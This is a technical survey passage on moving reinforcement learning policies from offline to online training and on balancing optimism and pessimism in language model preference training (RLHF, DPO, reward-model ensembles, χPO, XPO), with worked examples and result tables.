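Neural network policies trained offline often get worse at first when they start to act online, then improve, as happened with BOORL and HiP3. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* reports a median recovery time of 12,000 online steps over 24 runs, and every run had recovered by 38,000 steps. On a real robot, unlike in simulation, the policy may break something before it recovers.

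### Why the policy unlearns good behavior

Pessimistic training lowers the critic's estimates, and with neural networks it can lower the estimates of good actions too. Suppose the offline policy's usual action in some state is truly worth 0.80, but the critic estimates it at 0.30. Once online, the learner tries another action, worth 0.50, and gets returns of about that amount, so the critic rates this action above the usual one. The actor switches to it, and performance falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Performance recovers only after the critic corrects its estimate of the old action.

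After a few tries of a new action, a lower confidence bound (LCB) learner in a bandit would still penalize that action heavily. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers only the values of actions missing from the data, so it would no longer lower the new action's value.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in CQL on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object and puts it in a container. At the end of offline training, the average value estimate was far below the true returns, and it jumped when online training began. The success rate fell, then recovered while the estimates reached the right scale.

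A second problem appears if the learner discards its old data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, call it a "downward spiral". Suppose the policy reaches an unfamiliar state from which it could still earn 0.80, but the pessimistic critic assigns its next action a value of 0.10. That 0.10 becomes the training target for the action that led there, and then for the action before that. Good actions lose their high values in turn, although the rewards have not changed.

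On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and another offline method, IQL, fell to almost zero without the old data and never recovered. Both methods worked when their training batches included the old data.

### A floor under the values

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy, Cal-QL, keeps CQL's pessimism but limits how low it can push a value. CQL adds this term to the critic's training loss, with $\pi$ the learned policy:

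$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Minimizing the CQL penalty lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded actions. Cal-QL changes one line of code, replacing $Q(s,a)$ in the term for the policy's actions with $\max\{Q(s,a),V^{\mu}(s)\}$, where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the behavior policy's value. If an estimate is already below $V^{\mu}(s)$, the maximum no longer depends on it, so the penalty stops pushing it down. The learner can estimate $V^{\mu}(s)$ by adding up the rewards the recorded episode collected from $s$ onwards.

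If the behavior policy is worth 0.60 in the example, the good action's estimate stays at about 0.60 or above, and the action worth 0.50 no longer looks better. An action worth 0.70 might still look better, but switching to it loses only 0.10. The floor limits the loss from a bad switch to about 0.20, when it could otherwise reach 0.50.

Nakamoto and colleagues compared methods on 11 tasks with simulated mazes, a kitchen, a robot hand and the pick-and-place arm. Scores are out of 100, and regret is the average shortfall during online training, where 1 is the worst possible:

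| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL throughout | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL offline, then SAC without a penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC from scratch with the recorded data | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

The floor matters most when the data are narrow. On a maze task whose data all came from one scripted route, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With varied data from the same kind of maze, the two methods did about equally well, because CQL's estimates were already above the floor.

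### Reducing the pessimism

A floor leaves the penalty in place, and the penalty still slows learning. Zhou and colleagues started Cal-QL and SAC, which has no such penalty, from the same offline policy and critic, and SAC learned much faster. But the third row of the table shows that removing the penalty at the moment of the switch can be worse than keeping it. A bandit's penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, but CQL's has a fixed weight, so an engineer would have to lower it gradually. Hu and colleagues' scheduled switches from LCB to UCB showed that the timing is hard to choose in advance.

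A learner with an ensemble of critics can adjust its pessimism without retraining anything. Suppose five critics estimate an action's value at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. The minimum of all five is 8, the minimum of two picked at random averages 10, a single random critic averages 12, and the maximum is 16. The learner can use the minimum of all five offline and move step by step toward the maximum once it is online.

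Moving all the way to optimism is risky, however. O3F, a method that collects its online data optimistically, rose from 89 to 99 on one of Nakamoto and colleagues' medium-sized mazes but fell from 68 to 1 on a large one. Its average over ten tasks rose only from 44 to 45.

Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to give estimates for every degree of pessimism. Its input includes a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and its output is the highest value that the action's true value reaches with probability at least $1-\delta$:

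$$Q(s,a,\delta)=\sup\big\{q:\;\Pr[Q^{*}(s,a)\ge q]\ge 1-\delta\big\}$$

In the three-option record, option A averages 0.60 over 100 samples and option B averages 0.65 over 25. With a penalty of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, the estimates at $\delta=0.05$ are 0.43 for A and 0.30 for B, so the learner picks A. At $\delta=0.9$ they are 0.57 and 0.59, so it picks B. While it acts, the learner adjusts $\delta$ based on what it has observed. Hong and colleagues report that adjusting $\delta$ this way beat fixed degrees of conservatism on Atari games. They also suggest training the network to give upper bounds, which would let a learner move from pessimism to optimism during online training.

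### Training on old and new data from the start

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, skip offline training altogether. Their method, RLPD, starts from random networks and uses SAC with three changes:

1. Half of every training batch comes from the old dataset and half from the learner's own experience.
2. The critics use layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Ball and colleagues prove that a critic's estimate for any action, familiar or not, then cannot exceed the size of its last layer's weights.
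3. The learner trains ten critics and updates them many times for each step it takes.

The second change stops the critics from giving untried actions enormous values. Unlike CQL's penalty, it does not push their values below those of familiar actions, so the learner can still try them.

Over 21 tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method in each group of tasks. It solved six maze tasks in less than a third of the steps that earlier methods used. When Ball and colleagues cut the robot-hand data from 500 episodes to 22 human demonstrations, RLPD still beat earlier methods, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any task.

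RLPD still has one pessimistic option, which is to set its critics' targets using the lower of two critics' estimates instead of the estimate of one randomly chosen critic. This option did markedly worse on the hardest maze and on a simulated humanoid, so Ball and colleagues advise testing both settings.

### Why two sources of data can replace pessimism

RLPD works without a penalty on unfamiliar actions, and hybrid reinforcement learning, the theory of learning from a dataset and new experience together, offers an explanation. Nakamoto and colleagues, using the tools of a 2022 analysis by Song and colleagues, split the loss in one episode into two parts:

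$$V^{*}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\underbrace{V^{*}(s_0)-\max_a Q(s_0,a)}_{\text{values too low}}+\underbrace{\max_a Q(s_0,a)-V^{\pi}(s_0)}_{\text{values too high}}$$

The first part is large only if the critic underestimates the best policy's path, and old data that cover this path prevent the error. The second is large only if the critic overestimates the learner's own path. Online, the learner corrects this error by following the path and collecting data about it. Offline, it can't collect that data, so it needs a penalty to limit overestimation.

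Offline, a learner that follows the plain average on the eleven-arm record never recovers from a bad choice. Online, every pull of an overrated arm lowers its average, so the learner wastes only two or three rounds in total on bad arms. But if the good arm is the one with a single sample, that sample is negative in about 16% of records. The learner then hardly ever tries the good arm again, because all its new data come from the bad arms.

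Song and colleagues' regret bound, as Nakamoto and colleagues state it, is of order

$$C\,H\sqrt{dK\log|\mathcal F|}$$

for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Here $C$ is at least 1 and measures how badly the old data cover the best policy, $d$ measures how complex the exploration problem is, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of value functions the learner considers. The algorithm adds no bonus and no penalty. This is the main saving from the old data, since bonuses are hard to compute for neural networks. The bound on regret is not necessarily smaller. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) points out that it can be worse than that of a purely online learner when the old data have poor coverage.

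The same paper therefore uses a coverage measure that counts both the old data and the data the learner could still collect. In the corridor of 20 rooms, old data that stops at room 12 has an infinite coverage ratio for a policy that walks to the lever. If the learner's own episodes can reach rooms 12 to 20, the old and new data together cover the whole walk.

Nakamoto and colleagues' bound for Cal-QL is the smaller of two quantities. The first has the form of Song and colleagues' bound, with a coverage term no larger than theirs. The second is $K$ times the amount by which the behavior policy falls short of the best policy, plus a term that grows as $\sqrt K$. The second is smaller when the behavior policy is nearly as good as the best one.

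### Starting warm without the old data

Keeping a large offline dataset slows every online update, and sometimes the data are no longer available. Zhou and colleagues' method, WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), keeps only the offline policy and critic. The policy first acts unchanged for 5,000 steps while the learner stores the experience. The learner then trains with ordinary SAC (soft actor-critic), with ten critics and four updates per step, using only the experience it has collected online.

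These first steps give the critic data from states the policy actually reaches, so its estimates can adjust before the policy moves away from them. On three tasks, WSRL did much worse or varied more between runs without these steps. Starting with 5,000 transitions from the old dataset instead required no new data collection, but it also worked less well. WSRL's performance still dips at first but recovers quickly, and WSRL usually learned faster than Cal-QL and RLPD did with the whole dataset.

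Zhou and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to insert a block with pegs into a frame. They compared WSRL with *SERL* (2024), robot-learning software built on RLPD:

| Method | Online training time | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Offline Cal-QL policy | none | 13 |
| WSRL | 18 minutes, 11 of them warm-up | 20 |
| SERL with the same old data | 50 minutes | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues preferred to test with old data from an earlier learning run, which included many poor attempts, rather than with human demonstrations. The test covered a single task and does not show how SERL would have done with demonstrations.

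### Which remedy suits which starting point

WSRL relies on the offline policy and RLPD on the old data, and each does better on some tasks. WSRL beat RLPD by a wide margin in one large maze, but RLPD was far ahead on a task where a robot hand moves a ball. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explains this by comparing the offline policy's score with the average score of its data. On a scale from 0 to 1, Cal-QL's policy for the maze scored 0.25 and the data scored 0.11. For the ball task, the policy scored 0.01 and the data, which contained only successes, scored 1.

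They predicted that methods relying on the policy would win when the policy is better than the data, and methods relying on the data when the data are better. To test this they combined 21 datasets with three ways of training offline, which gave 63 settings, and ran each online method ten times per setting for 500,000 steps. The prediction was right in 45 settings and the opposite of the result in three:

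- The policy was better in 32 settings. Methods that relied on it won 24 of these and lost two.
- The data were better in 23 settings. Methods that relied on them won 19 and lost one.
- The two were about equal in eight settings. The methods differed significantly in six of these, though mostly by small amounts.

The next table gives the average results. The drop is the furthest the score fell in the first 50,000 steps. A gain is the best score reached, minus the score of the policy or of the data, whichever is higher:

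| Online method | Policy better: drop | Policy better: gain by 50,000 steps | Policy better: gain by 500,000 | Data better: gain by 50,000 | Data better: gain by 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −0.22 |
| Warm-up, as in WSRL | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Keep the offline penalty | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.32 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| Half old data | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
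| Half old data and new networks, as in RLPD | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.40 | −0.42 | 0.10 |
| Half old data and the offline penalty | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.37 | −0.17 |

When the offline policy is better than the data, keeping the penalty halves the drop but also reduces the final gain. This suggests starting with a strong penalty and weakening it later, although Li and colleagues did not test this. The penalty beat warm-up in only five of the 32 settings, and in those five the offline policy was already nearly as good as possible. When the data are better than the offline policy, little in the policy is worth keeping, and replacing its networks with random ones gives the best long-run result.

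The critic's errors on the old data show why warm-up is not enough when the policy is weak. In a typical case, the errors with a weak policy grew to more than ten times their peak with a strong one, and the critic's estimates diverged. Training on both the old and new data kept the estimates stable.

The averages don't show how much results vary between settings, often more than they vary between methods. The number of correct predictions also falls from 45 to 37 if the threshold for a real difference is raised from 0.05 to 0.1. Still, comparing two scores predicted the outcome better than comparing the critic's own estimates, which was right in only 51% of settings. An engineer has to run the offline policy a few times to get its score, but this takes far less time than trying every method.

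### A person who takes over

A person can also help a real robot during the switch to online training. In HIL-SERL, which builds on SERL's approach, an operator watches the robot train and corrects it with a hand controller when it goes wrong. The learner adds the corrections to its training data and continues with RLPD. The corrections show good actions in states the robot reached, and these actions may be missing from both the old data and the robot's own attempts.

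The operator's time is the cost of this help, so researchers report the intervention rate, the share of the robot's steps that a person controls. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares a new method, PACT, with a baseline that trains on the corrections with RLPD. PACT also uses preferences between short segments of behavior. The averages over five real tasks, from pressing a button to assembly, were:

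| | Baseline | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Intervention rate | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

If the steps were spread evenly over the training time, the operator controlled the robot for about 38 minutes with the baseline and 20 with PACT.

*UniIntervene* (2026) uses a software agent to intervene. On five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, it reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and an 8.6% higher average success rate. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), splits control among the learned policy, a program, and a routine that corrects the robot's path. A person can still override all three.

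In *Res-HIL* (2026), a robot had to put a peg into a hole. On the easy version, the method passed 90% success within a few minutes, sooner than HIL-SERL, and needed less human control as training went on. On the hard version, the operator had to keep helping for longer, though generally less than with HIL-SERL.

Each of these studies used its own robots and tasks, so their figures can't be used to rank the new methods. The intervention rate also understates the operator's work, because she has to watch even when the robot needs no help. A learner that asks a mentor for help, like the one in Plaut and colleagues' work, decides when to ask, so the mentor does not have to watch it.

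Human corrections can be poor. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, cites work on robot hands in which a badly matched takeover made the hand jump and left the policy worse. It therefore treats corrections as data of mixed quality.

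## How do optimism and pessimism enter language model preference training?

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually start from a fixed set of judgments, and some collect more while the model trains. They face the same choice between a penalty and a bonus as engineers who train robots, but with the added difficulty that people give the learner only comparisons between answers, not rewards.

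### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. It has four stages:

1. Engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. The result is the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. The starting model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people rank them or pick the better of two.
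3. A reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that makes the recorded choices as likely as possible.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The third stage needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everybody uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ for prompt $x$ is

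$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

If $a$ scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of comparisons. Only the difference in scores matters, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the win rates. The fourth stage maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the last two stages. As in the hospital example, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. DPO reads this backwards and treats $\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}$ as the score of $a$, apart from a constant for each prompt. It then trains the language model directly to make people's choices likely:

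$$\max_\pi\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $a_+$ is the preferred answer, $a_-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ 73% of the time and $\beta=0.5$, DPO trains the model to multiply the odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

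*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats preference training as a contextual bandit. Prompts are the states, whole answers are the actions, and the starting model is the behavior policy. The epistemic uncertainty is about what people prefer, and it is greatest for answers that the starting model rarely writes. Asking more people can't remove all uncertainty, because two people may disagree about the same pair of answers.

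### When the most likely reward is wrong

A reward model fitted by maximum likelihood, as in the third stage, can be accurate on the answers people compared and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose people compared answers A and B 999 times but compared A with a third answer, C, only once, and C won. The likelihood of that one result keeps rising as C's score rises, so the fit gives C the highest score allowed. If C's true score is 1 lower than A's, C still wins a single comparison 27% of the time, so a learner that picks the highest-scoring answer loses 0.27 on average. A million more comparisons of A and B would not reduce this loss.

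Zhu and colleagues prove that more data does not always fix this kind of failure. They give a four-action bandit where the greedy policy from the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons $n$. On the same bandit, the loss of a learner that uses a lower confidence bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

Their lower bound resembles Jin and colleagues' penalty for linear MDPs. Here $\phi$ holds the $d$ features of a prompt and answer, and $\hat\theta$ holds their fitted weights. The learner picks the answer with the highest value of

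$$\hat\theta^{\top}(\phi-v)-c\sqrt{(\phi-v)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi-v)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the products of feature differences between compared answers, because a comparison gives information only about how the two answers differ. The factor $c$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible.

The reference vector $v$ is new. Suppose that two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them never reveals the weight of the first feature, because they share it, so without $v$ the penalty on either answer can grow without limit. That weight does not affect which answer is better. Setting $v$ to (1, 0) removes it from the penalty, which leaves the penalty on (1, 1) at an ordinary size. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. In the example with three answers, A is the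 natural reference. C's single win is compatible at the 95% level with a score as much as 2.9 below A's, so the pessimistic learner stays with A.

Comparisons are also less informative when scores span a wide range, because a much better answer wins almost every time, and widening the gap further barely changes how often it wins. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range. It is about 5 if scores lie between -1 and 1, and about 150 if they lie between -5 and 5.

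Nobody can compute this penalty exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues list substitutes, such as conservative Q-learning. They include the penalty in InstructGPT's fourth stage because it keeps the policy near the data.

### Several reward models instead of one

When a language model trains for long against a fixed reward model, its true quality often rises at first and then falls, while the reward model's scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is a large-scale case of the spurious correlation that Jin and colleagues describe, because training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates.

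One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust an answer when they disagree. Suppose five of them score two answers as follows:

| | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Strange answer | −0.5, 0.2, 1.9, 2.4, 3.0 | 1.40 | −0.5 | 0.51 |

The average favors the strange answer, while both pessimistic rules favor the familiar one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares these three rules, using a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that the true quality of any answer can be measured. It tests them with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, and with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the fourth stage.

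With best-of-$n$ sampling, using the ensemble's lowest score or its average minus a variance penalty led to no over-optimization, but using the plain average did when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization and matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of KL penalty, but they eliminated over-optimization only when combined with a small KL penalty. The ensemble and the KL penalty thus seem to guard against partly different errors. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons can all overrate the same strange answer, and the variance penalty is then small because they agree.

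Ensembles take a lot of compute when each member is a large network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead uses one network with three output layers, each producing a score. With a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters, this reached about the same true quality as three separate networks and avoided the decline seen with a single score. True quality was measured by a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters. The three separate networks each needed three passes through the data, while the shared network needed one, so it took roughly a ninth of the training.

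### Why a KL penalty is weaker than pessimism

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty measures the wrong thing. They consider the coverage ratio of a policy, averaged over the answers that the policy itself gives:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right]$$

If the reward model's typical error on the starting model's answers is $\varepsilon$, its error on the new policy's answers is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio used in $C^{\pi}$, so it grows far more slowly. If the new policy always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in 20 times, the KL divergence is 3.0. If the starting model gave that answer only once in 2,000 times, the KL divergence rises to 7.6, while the error bound becomes ten times larger.

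Their remedy is to subtract $\beta$ times the ratio itself, which penalizes the chi-squared divergence. This divergence equals $C^{\pi}$ up to a constant factor and shift. The penalty limits how far training can raise any answer's probability. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Under the chi-squared penalty, the limit is on the order of $1+1/\beta$, or 11.

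Huang and colleagues build the penalty into DPO by replacing $\ln z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $z+\ln z$. Their method, χPO, also clips extreme values. They keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, and then the score can no longer be computed from the policy.

They illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible answers. The starting model gives a familiar answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. With 1,000 comparisons in the data, it gives each of two rare answers once in 2,000 times, and otherwise a poor answer worth 0. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. With a probability of about 13.5%, neither appears in any comparison, and the learner may then settle on the wrong one. Their formulas give these results:

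| $\beta$ | DPO: share of wrong rare answer | DPO: loss against always giving the familiar answer | χPO: share of wrong rare answer | χPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.2% | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.10 |

χPO is not better at every setting. At $\beta=0.2$ it is too cautious and still gives the poor answer 21% of the time. But it does well over a wide range of small $\beta$, while DPO's best loss is about 0.03, at a $\beta$ near 0.145. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which no value of $\beta$ gives DPO a good result.

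The example may also explain why DPO can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, as several groups have seen in practice. At $\beta=0.05$, the familiar answer falls from 50% to 4% because the probability moves to an answer that nobody compared.

For χPO, Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss against any comparison policy with coverage ratio $C$. Without constants and logarithms, it is

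$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}+\beta C+\frac{1}{\beta n}$$

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from over-optimization. With $C=4$ and 10,000 comparisons, $\beta=0.005$ makes all three terms 0.02. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent. But the best $\beta$ for χPO depends on $C$, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose it from data.

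They tested both methods on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, using a language model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often the resulting summaries beat a baseline. The table gives averages over three runs:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
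| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and the difference between DPO and χPO there is within the noise. χPO tolerates a badly chosen $\beta$ or too much training better than DPO does. It also declined after four passes at the larger $\beta$, but by less than DPO. The evidence comes from one small model and one task.

These guarantees also depend on the Bradley–Terry model, which implies that preferences are consistent. But people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No answer is then the best, so the goal becomes a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of that policy alone is not enough, because the learner also needs data about rival policies to know that none of them beats it. Without such data, every method falls short on at least one of two nearly identical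 problems by at least a constant amount, however many comparisons it has.

### Looking for answers the starting model rarely gives

If developers can collect comparisons during training, they can correct an overrated answer by having people judge it. But the model may never write the best answers, in which case nobody will judge them. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that checking a proof or program is often easier than writing one. Feedback could therefore take a model beyond what people can write, but only if the model produces something new to check.

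In each round of the simplest online version of DPO, the current model writes two answers, someone picks the better one, and DPO updates the model on all comparisons so far. New answers turn up only by chance. Xie and colleagues prove that on some problems with just two possible answers, this method can stay at least 1/8 short of the best result for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 260 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

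The model misses the better answer because it rarely samples it, not because of the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model gives that answer once in 268,000 times. At $\beta=0.01$, the penalty for always giving it is $0.01\times\ln 268{,}000$, or 0.125, so switching improves the objective if the answer's reward is higher by more than 0.125. But a model that samples from its own distribution would write the answer only about once in 268,000 attempts.

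Their method, XPO, adds one term to DPO. In each round the current model writes one answer and the starting model writes the other, $\tilde a_i$. The new policy minimizes

$$\alpha\sum_i\ln\pi(\tilde a_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\ln\sigma(\cdots)$$

where the second sum is DPO's objective and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The first term rewards the policy for giving less probability to the starting model's answers, as long as it still fits the comparisons.

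This counts as optimism because of how DPO encodes scores. When a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, the value of a prompt equals the score of any answer minus $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that answer. If a familiar answer has a score of 0.5, $\beta=0.1$, and the policy gives the answer only a tenth of its starting probability, the implied value of the prompt is $0.5+0.1\ln 10$, or 0.73. That policy can be optimal only if other answers score higher. Among policies that explain the comparisons about equally well, the bonus therefore selects one that implies a high value for the prompt.

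The number of rounds XPO needs grows with the coverage ratio of the worst-covered policy under the best dataset anyone could collect, rather than exponentially in $1/\beta$. With two possible answers, that ratio is at most 2. The proof assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum in each round. The bonus makes this minimization problem nonconvex, even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

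They tested XPO on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, in three rounds of training. A preference model supplied the comparisons instead of people. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are tests of chat quality, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, one round | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
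| XPO, one round | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO, three rounds, best and worst of eight answers | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO was slightly behind after one round and two or three points ahead after three rounds. Xie and colleagues warn that runs of the same method can differ by three or four points on the chat tests, so this lead could be due to chance. The method in the last row used four times as many answers, writing eight and comparing the best with the worst. This is a crude way of exploring, but it beat XPO on two of the three tests.

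### One objective with two signs

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put the bonus and the penalty into one formula, which needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty. When they fit the reward, they add a term for how much a policy could earn under it:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\big\{\text{misfit to the comparisons}-\text{sign}\times\alpha J^{*}(r)\big\}$$

Here $J^{*}(r)$ is the highest value any policy can reach under reward $r$, after subtracting the KL penalty. The sign is $+1$ when the learner can collect more comparisons and $-1$ when the data are fixed. Suppose two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, and a rare kind of answer is excellent under one and terrible under the other. The plus sign selects the first function, so the model tries the rare answers. The minus sign selects the second, so the model avoids them.

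Adding a constant to every score would raise $J^{*}$ without changing the fit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring that scores average zero over the answers of a chosen calibration policy. Under this condition, $J^{*}(r)$ becomes $-\beta$ times the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers, and the method reduces to DPO plus one term. The term pushes the model away from the calibration policy's answers in the online version and towards them in the offline version. Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for both versions when scores are linear in known features, and report improvements on summarization and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

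*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) also adds an optimistic term when fitting the reward, then rewrites the reward in terms of the policy. The term favors answers whose reward could be high, so that training does not settle too early on answers similar to those people have judged. Cen and colleagues interpret both this method and XPO as the online version of their own method with a different calibration policy.

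The minus sign works less well than the plus sign for networks as flexible as language models. If the calibration policy is the starting model, the offline version is DPO with extra training on the starting model's own answers. Huang and colleagues prove that this method can fail even when the data cover a good policy, unless the set of possible policies is convex, which it is not for language models. XPO's guarantee for the plus sign needs no such condition. χPO's penalty is largest on the rare answers that a reward model overrates, which a general pull towards the starting model does not single out.

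### A bonus under a KL penalty

Online training with a bonus normally keeps the KL penalty, so the bonus pushes the policy towards new answers while the penalty holds it near the starting model. The penalty's strength, $\beta$, determines how much the bonus changes the policy. Suppose the starting model gives a new answer once in 100,000 times, the new answer scores the same as the familiar one, and it gets a bonus of 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the new answer's odds by $e^{5}$, or about 148, and gives it about once in 675 times. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor is $e^{50}$, and the policy gives almost no other answer until comparisons reduce the score or the bonus.

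As in the hospital example, the KL penalty does not shrink as data accumulate. Even if people confirm that the new answer is better by 0.5, a learner without a bonus at $\beta=0.1$ still writes it only once in 675 times. A developer who wants the model to keep using the better answers that exploration finds therefore has to lower $\beta$, and Xie and colleagues concentrate on small $\beta$ for this reason. In offline training, lowering $\beta$ would risk over-optimization. In their view, the right value depends on the application, because staying near the starting model also matters for safety and reliability.

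## Which preference questions are worth putting to people?

A mentor who chooses an action can name one that the learner had not considered. A judge who compares two answers gives the learner at most one bit of information, and both answers may be bad. But developers can ask the judge long before deployment, when a terrible answer on her screen does no more harm than a good one.

This removes most of the reason for pessimism while developers collect labels. A pessimistic learner avoids an unfamiliar answer because giving it might lose reward, but nobody acts on an answer that only a paid judge reads. Pessimism becomes useful again once the language model answers users, because an overrated answer can then do harm. Until then the main expense is the judge's time, so developers have to choose which pairs to show her.

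### Four rules for choosing a pair

Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and an ensemble of reward models scores each answer. Each reward model turns a pair's two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer.

The simplest rule is to ask about the pair of responses on which these probabilities vary most. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) calls this rule infomax. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what it selects, using a prompt that asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral."

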